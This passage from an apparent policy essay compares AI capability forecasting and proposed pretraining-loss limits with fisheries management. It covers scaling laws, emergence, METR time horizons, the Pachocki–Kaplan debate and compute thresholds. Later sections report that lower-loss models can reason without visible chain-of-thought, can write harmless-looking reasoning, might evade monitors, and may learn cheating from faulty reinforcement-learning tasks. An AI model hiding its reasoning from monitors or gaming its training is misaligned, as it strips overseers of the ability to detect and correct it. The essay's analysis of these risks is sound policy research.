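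Still, developers have made some very good forecasts. In the best-known one, described in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI predicted the final loss of GPT-4, then its largest model, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It fitted a curve of the form L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is training compute and c is again a floor. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the training run began, without using any partial results, and the final loss fell very close to the curve. It measured the loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data.

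This is remarkable by the standards of fisheries. Two assessments of the same stock in the same year typically differ by a factor of 1.4, even though they estimate fish that already exist. OpenAI made its forecast before the model existed. The two versions of the Chinchilla formula, one of them faulty, differ by only about 4% for the larger model in the worked example.

A hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.12 under the original constants and by 0.09 under the corrected ones, so a 4% error in the loss is as large as most of that improvement. How much the error matters depends on how a given drop in loss changes a model's abilities.

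OpenAI also tried to forecast an ability. It predicted how often GPT-4 would solve the short programming problems in HumanEval, based on results from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training finished. The predictions were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The method only works for problems that the small models solve at least occasionally, because it extrapolates from their success rate. This greatly limits its use for forecasting dangerous abilities, since the most concerning ones are those that small models don't have.

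The report also says that some capabilities "remain hard to predict". Its example is a task called Hindsight Neglect, on which OpenAI's earlier models had done worse as they got larger. That trend suggested GPT-4 would do badly, but it did very well.

### Emergence and the choice of metric

Researchers call an ability emergent when it appears in larger models but smaller models showed no sign of it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of examples. OpenAI's GPT-3 models were very poor at three-digit addition and subtraction until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when their performance jumped. The performance of Google's LaMDA models jumped at about 10^23 FLOP, so the threshold for the same skill differed between model families.

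Their most instructive case is a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. OpenAI's researchers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and proposed trying a different design. Chinchilla also failed, but Google's later PaLM, a model of broadly the same type as GPT-3 trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, scored above chance. OpenAI's explanation was reasonable, but the problem seems to have been that the earlier models were too small.

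If dangerous abilities arrive like this, a regulator who tests every model and finds nothing learns very little about the next one.

The following year, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer has k tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p. If the test gives credit only for a perfect answer, and errors are independent, the model passes with probability p^k. As models grow, p can rise smoothly while p^k stays near zero at first, then climbs sharply.

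Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on the arithmetic tasks where GPT-3 had seemed to jump. When they counted the wrong digits instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, performance improved smoothly with size. When they used many more test questions, the small models scored above chance even under the strict marking. These models had looked incapable because a test with 100 questions can't detect a success rate of a fraction of a percent. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple choice, neither of which gives partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues also made abilities appear to emerge in small image networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

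This is a strong argument about the published examples, and Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated it. They conceded that strict metrics can hide gradual progress, but thought this couldn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks. That reply seems weak, since multiple-choice grading is all-or-nothing too.

A better reply is that the all-or-nothing result is often the one that matters. Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* gives the example of 15 + 23, where 37 is closer to the correct answer than −2.591 but no more useful. The point is stronger for dangerous abilities, because an attacker who completes 49 of the 50 steps needed to break into a network has not broken in, and someone who nearly makes a pathogen has not made one. The table applies the p^k formula to tasks of this kind.

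| Success rate per step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% |
| 0.98 | 82% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 60% |

Per-step accuracy rises from 0.90 in the first row to 0.99 in the last, and success on the 50-step task rises from about one attempt in 200 to about three in five. An evaluator who gave the weaker model 100 attempts at this task would have about a 60% chance of seeing no successes.

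Real tasks don't follow the formula exactly. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors aren't independent, and a model that can detect and correct its mistakes will do better than p^50. But a long task that requires most steps to go right will usually still have a steep curve.

If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a regulator could in principle track the smooth change in per-step accuracy and get some warning before the jump. The regulator would need to know what the steps are and estimate the accuracy on each one very precisely. If the true accuracy is 0.99, a forecast of 0.98 is only about 1% off, but it implies a 36% chance of success on the 50-step task instead of 60%. Raising the estimate to the fiftieth power magnifies the error much more than the harvest control rule in the worked fisheries example, which squared the error in the biomass estimate.

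Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the emergence of abilities in models to an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump improves gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. People know to measure height for a hurdle, but they may not know how to break a complex task into predictable parts until a person or model has solved it. So even a perfect forecast of a model's loss might not reveal which tasks it could do that a model with a tenth of the compute could not.

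Some jumps also remain when researchers change the metric. Wei gives the example of turning phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, where the loss on the task itself has a kink that breaks the earlier trend. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, accepts that metrics explain some reported cases but cites several studies that found sharp transitions in continuous measures as well.

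For a regulator, being able to forecast the strict score from the smooth one matters more than whether emergence is "real". When Wei wrote the reply, there was no substantial evidence that anyone could do this. Researchers have worked on the problem a good deal since.

### From loss to ability

The most encouraging result for a limit based on loss comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether they had reached that loss by being large or by training for longer.

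On eight of the test sets, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, made up of exam questions and mathematical word problems, every model performed at the level of guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores began to climb. The threshold was nearly the same for all four, although they differed in language and format. When Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions with continuous measures, such as the probability the model gave to the right answer, the turning point remained.

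A loss of 2.2 looks a lot like B_lim, the fisheries reference point for the lower limit of a spawning stock. If dangerous abilities had similar thresholds, a regulator could set a limit just above them.

The 2.2 threshold applies only to those models and that text. Loss depends on how hard the text is to predict and on how the software divides it into tokens, so the 1.94 in the Chinchilla example doesn't show that Chinchilla was well past the threshold. Du and colleagues claim their result only for a fixed body of text, method of dividing it and model architecture. *Small-Scale Experiments*, a 2026 review, however, cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which the link between loss and ability survived changes in architecture and even in the way of dividing text, as long as the training data stayed the same. But developers have every reason to look for better data. A rule that set one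 loss value for all of them would compare models trained on different data, and that difference breaks the link between loss and ability.

Du and colleagues also found their threshold by training models on both sides of it. The scores of models with a loss above 2.2 on those tests did not show where the threshold would be. Fisheries scientists have the same difficulty with MSY.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, asked how often the link between loss and task performance is regular enough to extrapolate. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling, looking for a smooth curve that becomes a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They found one for 18 tasks, or 39%. On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, showed no trend or was too noisy to reveal one.

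The 39% figure may be too pessimistic, because some irregular curves come from weak experiments. In an example from Lourie and colleagues, a reading test called BoolQ showed no trend in one group of models, apparently because their losses were too similar, but showed one in a group with a wider range of losses. The tasks are also ordinary academic benchmarks, and the share would probably be different for others. Lourie and colleagues say only that the method is unreliable as researchers currently practice it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites more recent work in which accuracy followed simple curves in training compute when the researchers controlled the conditions.

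Their other finding is harder to explain away. To compare models trained on different data, one has to measure their losses on the same text, and the choice of text can reverse the result. They compared two popular training datasets, C4 and RedPajama, using a test of conversational question answering. Models trained on RedPajama seemed to do better for a given loss when they measured loss on ordinary web text, but models trained on C4 seemed to do better when they measured it on computer code. A regulator would have to choose a text, and neither of these is obviously the right one.

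Average loss may be too crude a measure for predicting accuracy. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) criticizes the usual practice of feeding it into an S-shaped curve, and proposes a neural network that uses the losses on individual tokens and the language model's past scores. Fisheries scientists face a similar choice between surplus production models and age-structured models. As in fisheries, the more detailed method is likely to need more data and have more ways to go wrong.

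All of this concerns models before post-training, which can change their performance a great deal without changing their pretraining loss or pretraining compute. Even before post-training, models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially in what they can do, according to earlier work cited in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026).

### Forecasts from compute and release date

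Some forecasters don't use loss. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of predicting the benchmark scores of the best available models. Each method starts from either a model's training compute or its release date. Two predict the score directly. The other four first predict an intermediate measure of general ability and then use it to predict the score. This measure is either a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, or an Elo rating, a chess-style rating based on people's choices between two chatbots' answers.

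Pimpale and colleagues tested each method on 38 existing models by fitting it to older models and predicting newer ones. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error for frontier models, on a scale where a perfect benchmark score is 1.

| Starting point | Straight to the score | Through an Elo rating | Through a capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.119 | 0.197 | 0.105 |
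| Release date | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.082 |

The best method was off by about 8 percentage points and the worst by about 20. An error of 8 points is good enough for planning but less reassuring as the basis for a legal threshold. That figure probably understates the method's error, because there were few frontier models to test on and some test periods lasted only two months. Pimpale and colleagues say they have little evidence of how the methods would perform over longer periods.

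Release date did better than compute in both two-step methods, which is a bit surprising. The likely reason is that the date reflects everything that improves over time, including better algorithms and bigger training runs. But this makes it an awkward basis for regulation. A forecast from the date gives an expected score for the best model in, say, March. The forecast is the same for every developer planning a release that month, so it can't help an official decide which training runs to allow.

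Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast scores on three tests of AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, they predicted that the best agents would solve 87% by January 2026, but that agents with a simple setup would solve only 54%. Their data already contained a similar gap, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solving about 33% of the problems with the researchers' own basic tools and 62% with the best public ones. A forecast of what a model can do therefore depends heavily on how much effort people will put into using it.

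The forecast for RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, was that agents would match human experts around December 2026, with a 95% range of nearly eight years, from August 2025 to May 2033. A regulator might want to know about this ability more than most because it bears on whether AI can speed up its own development.

They also warned that they had fitted their curves mostly to models whose gains came from pretraining. Developers were by then starting to get large gains from having models reason at length before answering, so progress could be faster than forecast.

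### The time-horizon trend

The most influential trend in AI capabilities comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed measuring a model by the length of the tasks it can do. METR times human experts on a range of tasks, mostly in software, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, not that the model works for two hours.

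The time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. A time horizon is easier for a regulator to interpret than loss, because an official can picture a task that takes a skilled programmer a day.

The trend has had mixed success as a forecast. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4.9 hours according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data. Doubling every seven months from there would give about 18 hours by the end of 2026. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, describes a forecast based on much the same reasoning. The forecaster allowed for some acceleration and predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. In February 2026, two and a half months after Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 was released with an estimated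 horizon of 12 hours. Horizons had kept growing exponentially, as the trend predicted, but within weeks of the start of the year the predicted rate looked too slow.

It is hard to know how much weight to give that, because the 12-hour estimate is so uncertain. Metavert gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 60.6 hours, which spans about two years of progress at one doubling every seven months. The horizon also depends on the required success rate, falling from 12 hours at 50% to about 70 minutes at 80%.

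Part of the problem is that METR is running out of long tasks. Its suite has about 230 tasks from about 80 families, but few are very long, and METR has often had to guess how long a human would take on the longest ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends the trend to predict when agents will manage a week's or a year's work, follows METR in excluding models above that limit. This is sensible, but it removes the most capable models from the data, and those are the ones that would interest a regulator most. The paper also notes that its error bands reflect differences among the models but not the uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks.

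Choices in the statistical analysis matter less. In a March note, METR (2026) estimated that capping the length of tasks at eight hours would lower the 50% horizons by 10 to 15%, which is small compared with the error bars. The 80% horizons were less certain and should perhaps be about 20% higher.

But horizons vary widely by subject. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reported that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. For making coffee in the real world, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes. So a regulator couldn't assume that a horizon in software also holds for biology or hacking, and would have to measure each dangerous field separately.

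### The missing link to harm

The scientists who assessed northern cod made serious mistakes, but they were estimating the amount of cod. A fisheries model forecasts what the law protects, so when the scientists cut their estimate in 1989, nobody needed a further theory to work out what it meant for the quota.

A scaling law forecasts a model's loss, its average error in predicting text, which nobody wants to limit for its own sake. Even if OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss to ten decimal places, it would still have had to train and test the model to learn what it could do in chemistry or computer security. The tests would then give the regulator one pairing of a loss with a set of abilities. On the evidence so far, that pairing would be a fair guide to other pretrained models with the same training data, at least for the abilities tested. It would be a poor guide to a competitor's model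 with different data, or to an ability that appears only at a lower loss than anyone has reached.

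## Pretraining loss as a limit on development

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that AI developers agree on levels of pretraining loss and promise not to go below them until they could better understand and monitor their models. This is the closest anyone in AI has come to proposing a fisheries-style reference point. Less than two weeks later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that loss was a poor basis for a limit unless it was combined with other measures. Both published internal figures that AI companies almost never share, so outsiders can check much of the argument.

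### Pachocki's proposal

The proposal assumes that new AI abilities come mainly from better text prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers' many techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from the simple process of training a model to predict a very large body of text. If this is right, a regulator could track how well models predict text instead of guessing which abilities to test for.

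Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so its logarithm is the loss. Pachocki published this logarithm for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, all scored on the same held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase. The table uses values from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* (2026). Its middle column converts each loss into the typical probability the model gave the correct next token.

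| Loss | Typical probability | What OpenAI saw at about this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, and the first productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Over 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Not yet known |

The earlier rows record what OpenAI noticed once it already had a model at that level, while the last row is an extrapolation. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities in that window, but he writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and says OpenAI may not be testing for them today (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

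Pachocki wants an industry standard that sets a first limit on development and specifies what developers must achieve before they go beyond it. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. These monitors check the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, looking for signs that the model is about to do something it shouldn't. The scheme somewhat resembles ICES's advice of zero catch for a badly depleted stock, because that advice also lasts until a condition is met.

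It is still far from being a rule. Pachocki doesn't say what loss the first limit should be set at or who would check compliance, as Abu-Fadel points out. It would also be a voluntary commitment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the essay warmly, but that doesn't make it company policy, and several OpenAI researchers soon said that it wasn't a specific proposal.

Pachocki concedes four weaknesses, listed in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), which was written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Different companies' pretraining losses are hard to compare. Loss has no direct connection with the evaluations that developers use to decide what to do. It does not reflect advances made outside pretraining. And nobody knows the lowest loss that any model could reach on the data.

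The floor determines how much a given fall in loss means. Suppose the loss falls from 0.76 to 0.70. If the floor is 0.60, the avoidable error has fallen from 0.16 to 0.10, a cut of 38%. If the floor is 0.30, it has fallen from 0.46 to 0.40, a cut of 13%. The same two readings could therefore come from a model close to the limit of what pretraining can do or from one still far from it.

### The acceleration in 2026

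OpenAI's figures also appear to show that pretraining loss has recently begun to fall much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After a break in February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

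A developer would get from 0.76 to the 0.68–0.70 window in about five or six months at the faster rate, or roughly three years at the older one. American regulators needed five months to turn a mackerel assessment into a new quota, so if the faster rate is real, a regulator would have to choose a limit before knowing much about the models just above it.

There is reason to be cautious about the faster rate, which rests on less than a year of data at the end of the series, where Edgar and colleagues found the phantom recoveries in fish stocks. The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI measures its models directly, while fish stocks have to be reconstructed from catches. The fall also spans several models. In Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says it began with GPT-5.3 and describes a huge gap between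 GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and a model that OpenAI has not released.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve might be an artifact of the measurement. OpenAI tests on code, and recent models train on more code than older ones did, so they might have improved more at predicting code than at predicting everything else. OpenAI also admits that it has only a small amount of held-out data. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artifact but accepts that it could be.

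Mowshowitz also mentions that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer method has a larger vocabulary and so usually needs fewer tokens. Without a correction, this would raise the loss per token and make the early decline look slower than it was. That alone couldn't produce a break in February 2026 unless OpenAI changed its method again around then.

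Even if the acceleration is real, its cause is unclear. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) asks for the same chart with training compute in place of dates, which would help show whether OpenAI had used more compute or found better methods. The difference matters for regulation because a limit on compute would not restrain improvements in methods.

### Comparing one company's loss with another's

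Each company has its own tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic's produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Shorter tokens are easier to predict, because a model that has seen the first half of a long word can usually guess the rest. Anthropic's models therefore get a lower loss per token than equally good OpenAI models, and would seem closer to any limit on loss per token.

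Suppose two equally good models read the same passage of 1,000 bytes (for plain English or code, about 1,000 characters). The first company's tokenizer cuts it into 250 tokens and the second's into 320:

250 × 0.80 = 200

320 × 0.625 = 200

The probability of the passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the token losses add up to the passage's loss. Both models give the passage the same probability, e^−200, yet a limit of 0.70 per token would stop the second company and let the first continue.

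A limit on loss per token would also be easy to dodge. If the first company switched to longer tokens and cut the passage into 200 of them, its loss would be 200/200 = 1.00 per token. Its model would appear to have dropped from above GPT-4 to about the level of GPT-3.5, even though its abilities hadn't changed.

Dividing by bytes solves this, since the passage has 1,000 bytes under any tokenizer. Both models then score 0.20 per byte. Three OpenAI researchers answered objections like Davidmanheim's by saying that such an adjustment wasn't hard, which is true. But part of Davidmanheim's complaint was that a good-faith attempt at a common rule shouldn't leave a competitor to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

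Counting bytes doesn't make losses comparable if each company uses its own test data. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so Kaplan warns that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). A limit that applies to all companies needs a shared dataset, which Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could make fairly easily.

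The choice of text could still cause disputes, because Lourie and colleagues found that it can change which of two training datasets looks better. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov, then at the research group Aether, measured the losses of 19 publicly downloadable models on three datasets each of web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, and adjusted for their tokenizers. More reassuringly, the results for the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, though single datasets sometimes agreed less well. This also counts somewhat against Ord's worry about code, at least for these models. A regulator would probably do best to average losses over several kinds of text, and would have to keep replacing the texts with ones newer than the models' training data, as Ivanov did.

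### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the proposal and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He calls loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks it is a bad limit because it doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning.

Kaplan compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of one capability index, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

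| Model | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 15.5 points apart. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less. A law forbidding any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also have nearly identical losses but different scores, at 130, 133 and 140.

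The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is 22 points. Ivanov cites a trend of 16.6 points a year for the best models on Epoch's public index. If Anthropic's version uses a similar scale, a limit on pretraining loss would have missed about 16 months of progress at that rate.

Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss indicates the least it can do but not the most. A regulator needs to know the most a model at a given loss could do, because the danger in AI is that a model is more capable than the measure suggests, whereas in a fishery the danger is that there are fewer fish than estimated.

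Kaplan's examples do come from a period that makes loss look especially uninformative. OpenAI's losses hardly changed until 2026, so they could explain little of the improvement in its models. GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 and was not much better on this measure, and Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from post-training. Once losses began to fall quickly in 2026, Pachocki saw new abilities arrive with them. But a legal limit would have to work in both kinds of period, and it would create another like the first, because a cap would stop the loss from falling while everything else kept improving.

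Kaplan also thinks that developers could easily make their losses look worse. In a crude example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never writes the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its loss becomes infinite at the first Z in the test data, though the model might be extremely capable.

A milder version would be just as easy. Suppose a developer trained a model with a loss of 0.76 to move a tenth of every real token's probability to a nonsense token that never occurs in text. The correct token would always get 0.9 times its former probability, so the loss would rise by −ln 0.9 = 0.105 to about 0.87, close to GPT-4.5's. The model would still rank the real tokens in the same order, and the developer could delete the nonsense token before anyone used the model.

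Tricks like this work because loss depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a model with lower perplexity is not always more accurate.

An auditor would spot a missing Z or a nonsense token. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and give the model some extra training to bring out any ability the company had hidden. That extra training would be the closest equivalent to a research survey in a fishery, a measurement that the regulated party doesn't control. It would be harder to judge a company that started training its models to predict several tokens at once or to fill in gaps, because it could be unclear whether the company was cheating or had found a better method. Davidmanheim still thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most of the alternatives.

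Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap might make AI more dangerous. If developers couldn't improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, perhaps applying it more heavily to smaller pretrained models. A badly designed training task can reward cheating. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, Anthropic has thousands of training tasks and some evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan describes this evidence as preliminary and circumstantial, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The objection is plausible, but nobody knows how large the effect would be.

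### What Kaplan would measure instead

Kaplan wants to keep tracking loss but add three measures. One is a score for overall capability after all training is complete, such as the Epoch index. Another is a direct test of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it. The last is an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would verify the results.

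The choice follows from the danger that concerns Kaplan most, AI improving itself without human oversight. Research speed bears directly on this danger, and evading monitors affects whether people would notice it. Anthropic had already published some related figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's research AI carries out, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Kaplan connects the new measures with a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research.

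These measures are closer to the harm than loss is, and a capability score would have ranked o3 and GPT-4.5 correctly. But a company can measure capability only once it has the model. It can forecast loss before the training run begins, sometimes very accurately, so a limit on loss could in principle stop a run before it starts. This seems an important advantage and is a reason to keep loss in the set, even if it is the weakest guide to what the finished model can do.

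Kaplan's set of four measures also lacks the values at which a company would have to stop. The company would also need a rule for when the measures disagree, as loss and the index did over GPT-4.5 and o3. The most cautious rule would halt a model that crossed any one limit. It would have stopped GPT-4.5 for its loss even though o3 was more capable, and developers would certainly object to that.

### How much a cap on loss would slow progress

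Ivanov tried to estimate how fast models would improve if their loss stayed the same. The 19 models in the study were reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted an equation of this form:

index score = a + b × loss + c × release date

Loss here means the pretrained model's loss before post-training, and the index is Epoch's public one. The constant c is the yearly gain among models with the same loss. It came to 6.9 points, with a 95% range of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models as a group gained 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so the gain at the same loss was 52% of that, with a range of 35% to 75%.

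If the same ratio held under a cap, two years at a fixed loss would yield about 14 points of progress instead of 27, so the cap would delay progress by roughly one year. That delay could be well worth having if developers used it to get better at monitoring their models, though it is much less than one would expect from a "limit".

Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the most advanced closed models. OpenAI's models gained 22 points on Anthropic's version of the index from GPT-4o to o3, in about a year and with almost no change in loss. That was much faster than 6.9 points a year, but reasoning models first appeared in that period, and such a jump may not happen again.

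The estimate also describes developers who were free to improve pretraining. Under a cap, they would move people and computing power into post-training, so progress at a fixed loss would probably speed up. But post-training might run out of easy gains without better pretrained models to work on. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could then probably help build even more capable models, in which case the cap would not have prevented the outcome Kaplan fears most.

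### Lower loss and hidden reasoning

Pretraining loss is worth watching because it is linked to capability and because lower loss seems to make models harder to monitor. The effect on monitoring connects loss to harm more directly than anything in the scaling laws does.

A monitor can read a model's reasoning when the model has to write it out to solve a hard problem, but a model that can solve the problem without writing anything could also plan something harmful without leaving a record for the monitor to read. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, found that models with a lower pretraining loss reason better without a chain of thought. It concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent, but warned that its measures were imperfect proxies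 for monitorability.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence for the same relationship and asks every frontier developer to publish it for its own models. Specifically, draganover wants to see each model's loss beside the time horizon it reaches without a chain of thought. A chart like that might be more useful to a regulator than Pachocki's list of abilities. It would measure how much work a model could do out of a monitor's sight, and an official could at least argue for a particular limit on that.

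This makes sense of Pachocki's suggestion that a limit should last until somebody develops a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. If the present monitors work less well as loss falls, it is reasonable to stop lowering loss until there are better ones. But the same OpenAI study found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. A model with more control could more easily write reasoning that looks harmless. So a cap on loss would slow one threat to monitoring but encourage developers to do more of these two kinds of training, which lends some support to Kaplan's objection.

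### Advances that accumulate behind a cap

Larsen and colleagues consider a simple version of the proposal, in which companies agree not to train any model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They think it would help, but less than other ways of slowing AI down. It would at least create a numerical standard, which companies could amend when they found loopholes and later extend to post-training.

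They worry most that research would continue. A company could keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them in a new frontier model, and the unused methods would accumulate. If someone leaked or stole them, another developer could jump ahead. If the limit ended, or a company broke it, capabilities could rise quickly towards the level they would have reached without the limit. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Anthropic raised the same problem.

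A closed fishery usually becomes safer to reopen with time, because the remaining fish can grow and breed. A cap on loss might become riskier to lift the longer it lasted, as a fishery closure would if the fleet spent it fitting better sonar. Larsen and colleagues reply that almost every way of slowing AI has this drawback, and that a delay does net harm only if the harm from the later rush outweighs the benefit of the extra time. Regulators could also relax the limit gradually or never lift it.

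Some people would prefer to restrict the research as well as the training runs. The AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman argues in a comment on Davidmanheim's post that restricting capable models is the wrong approach, and favors caps on the computing power that companies spend on improving AI. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define what such a cap would cover. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. That would be hard to manipulate, but it would also restrict the computing power available for safety research. They therefore propose a narrower definition, and accept that it will sometimes count work that doesn't speed up AI development at all.

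## Compute thresholds and where the number 10^26 comes from

Several governments have already written training compute into law, which gives it a large advantage over pretraining loss as the basis for a limit. Most of the American texts use 10^26 FLOP. Fisheries scientists work out the reference point B_lim from evidence of harm, but the public record contains no such calculation for 10^26.

### How much computing 10^26 FLOP is

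For each token it reads, a model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. During training, the computer needs about four more to work out how each parameter should change. This gives the rule behind the Chinchilla sums:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For a model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of text, that is

6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26 FLOP

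or about 170 times the compute of Chinchilla. Many large models use only some of their parameters on any one token, and only these active parameters count. A model with a tenth as many active parameters and ten times as much text would take the same amount of compute.

An H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, can do about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they average 40% of that speed, 100,000 of them do 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

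Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but twice as fast, so 100,000 chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks instead of a month. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the cost at about $70 million for 35 million chip-hours, or $104 million with an allowance for bugs and failed runs. An inspector who knew that 100,000 chips had run for a month would also need to know the precision of the arithmetic to tell whether they had performed 10^26 FLOP or twice that.

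People often confuse this total with a speed. A September 2024 ABC News article, *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, describes the threshold as 10^26 operations per second, about a million times the top speed of those 100,000 chips.

### Why regulators like compute

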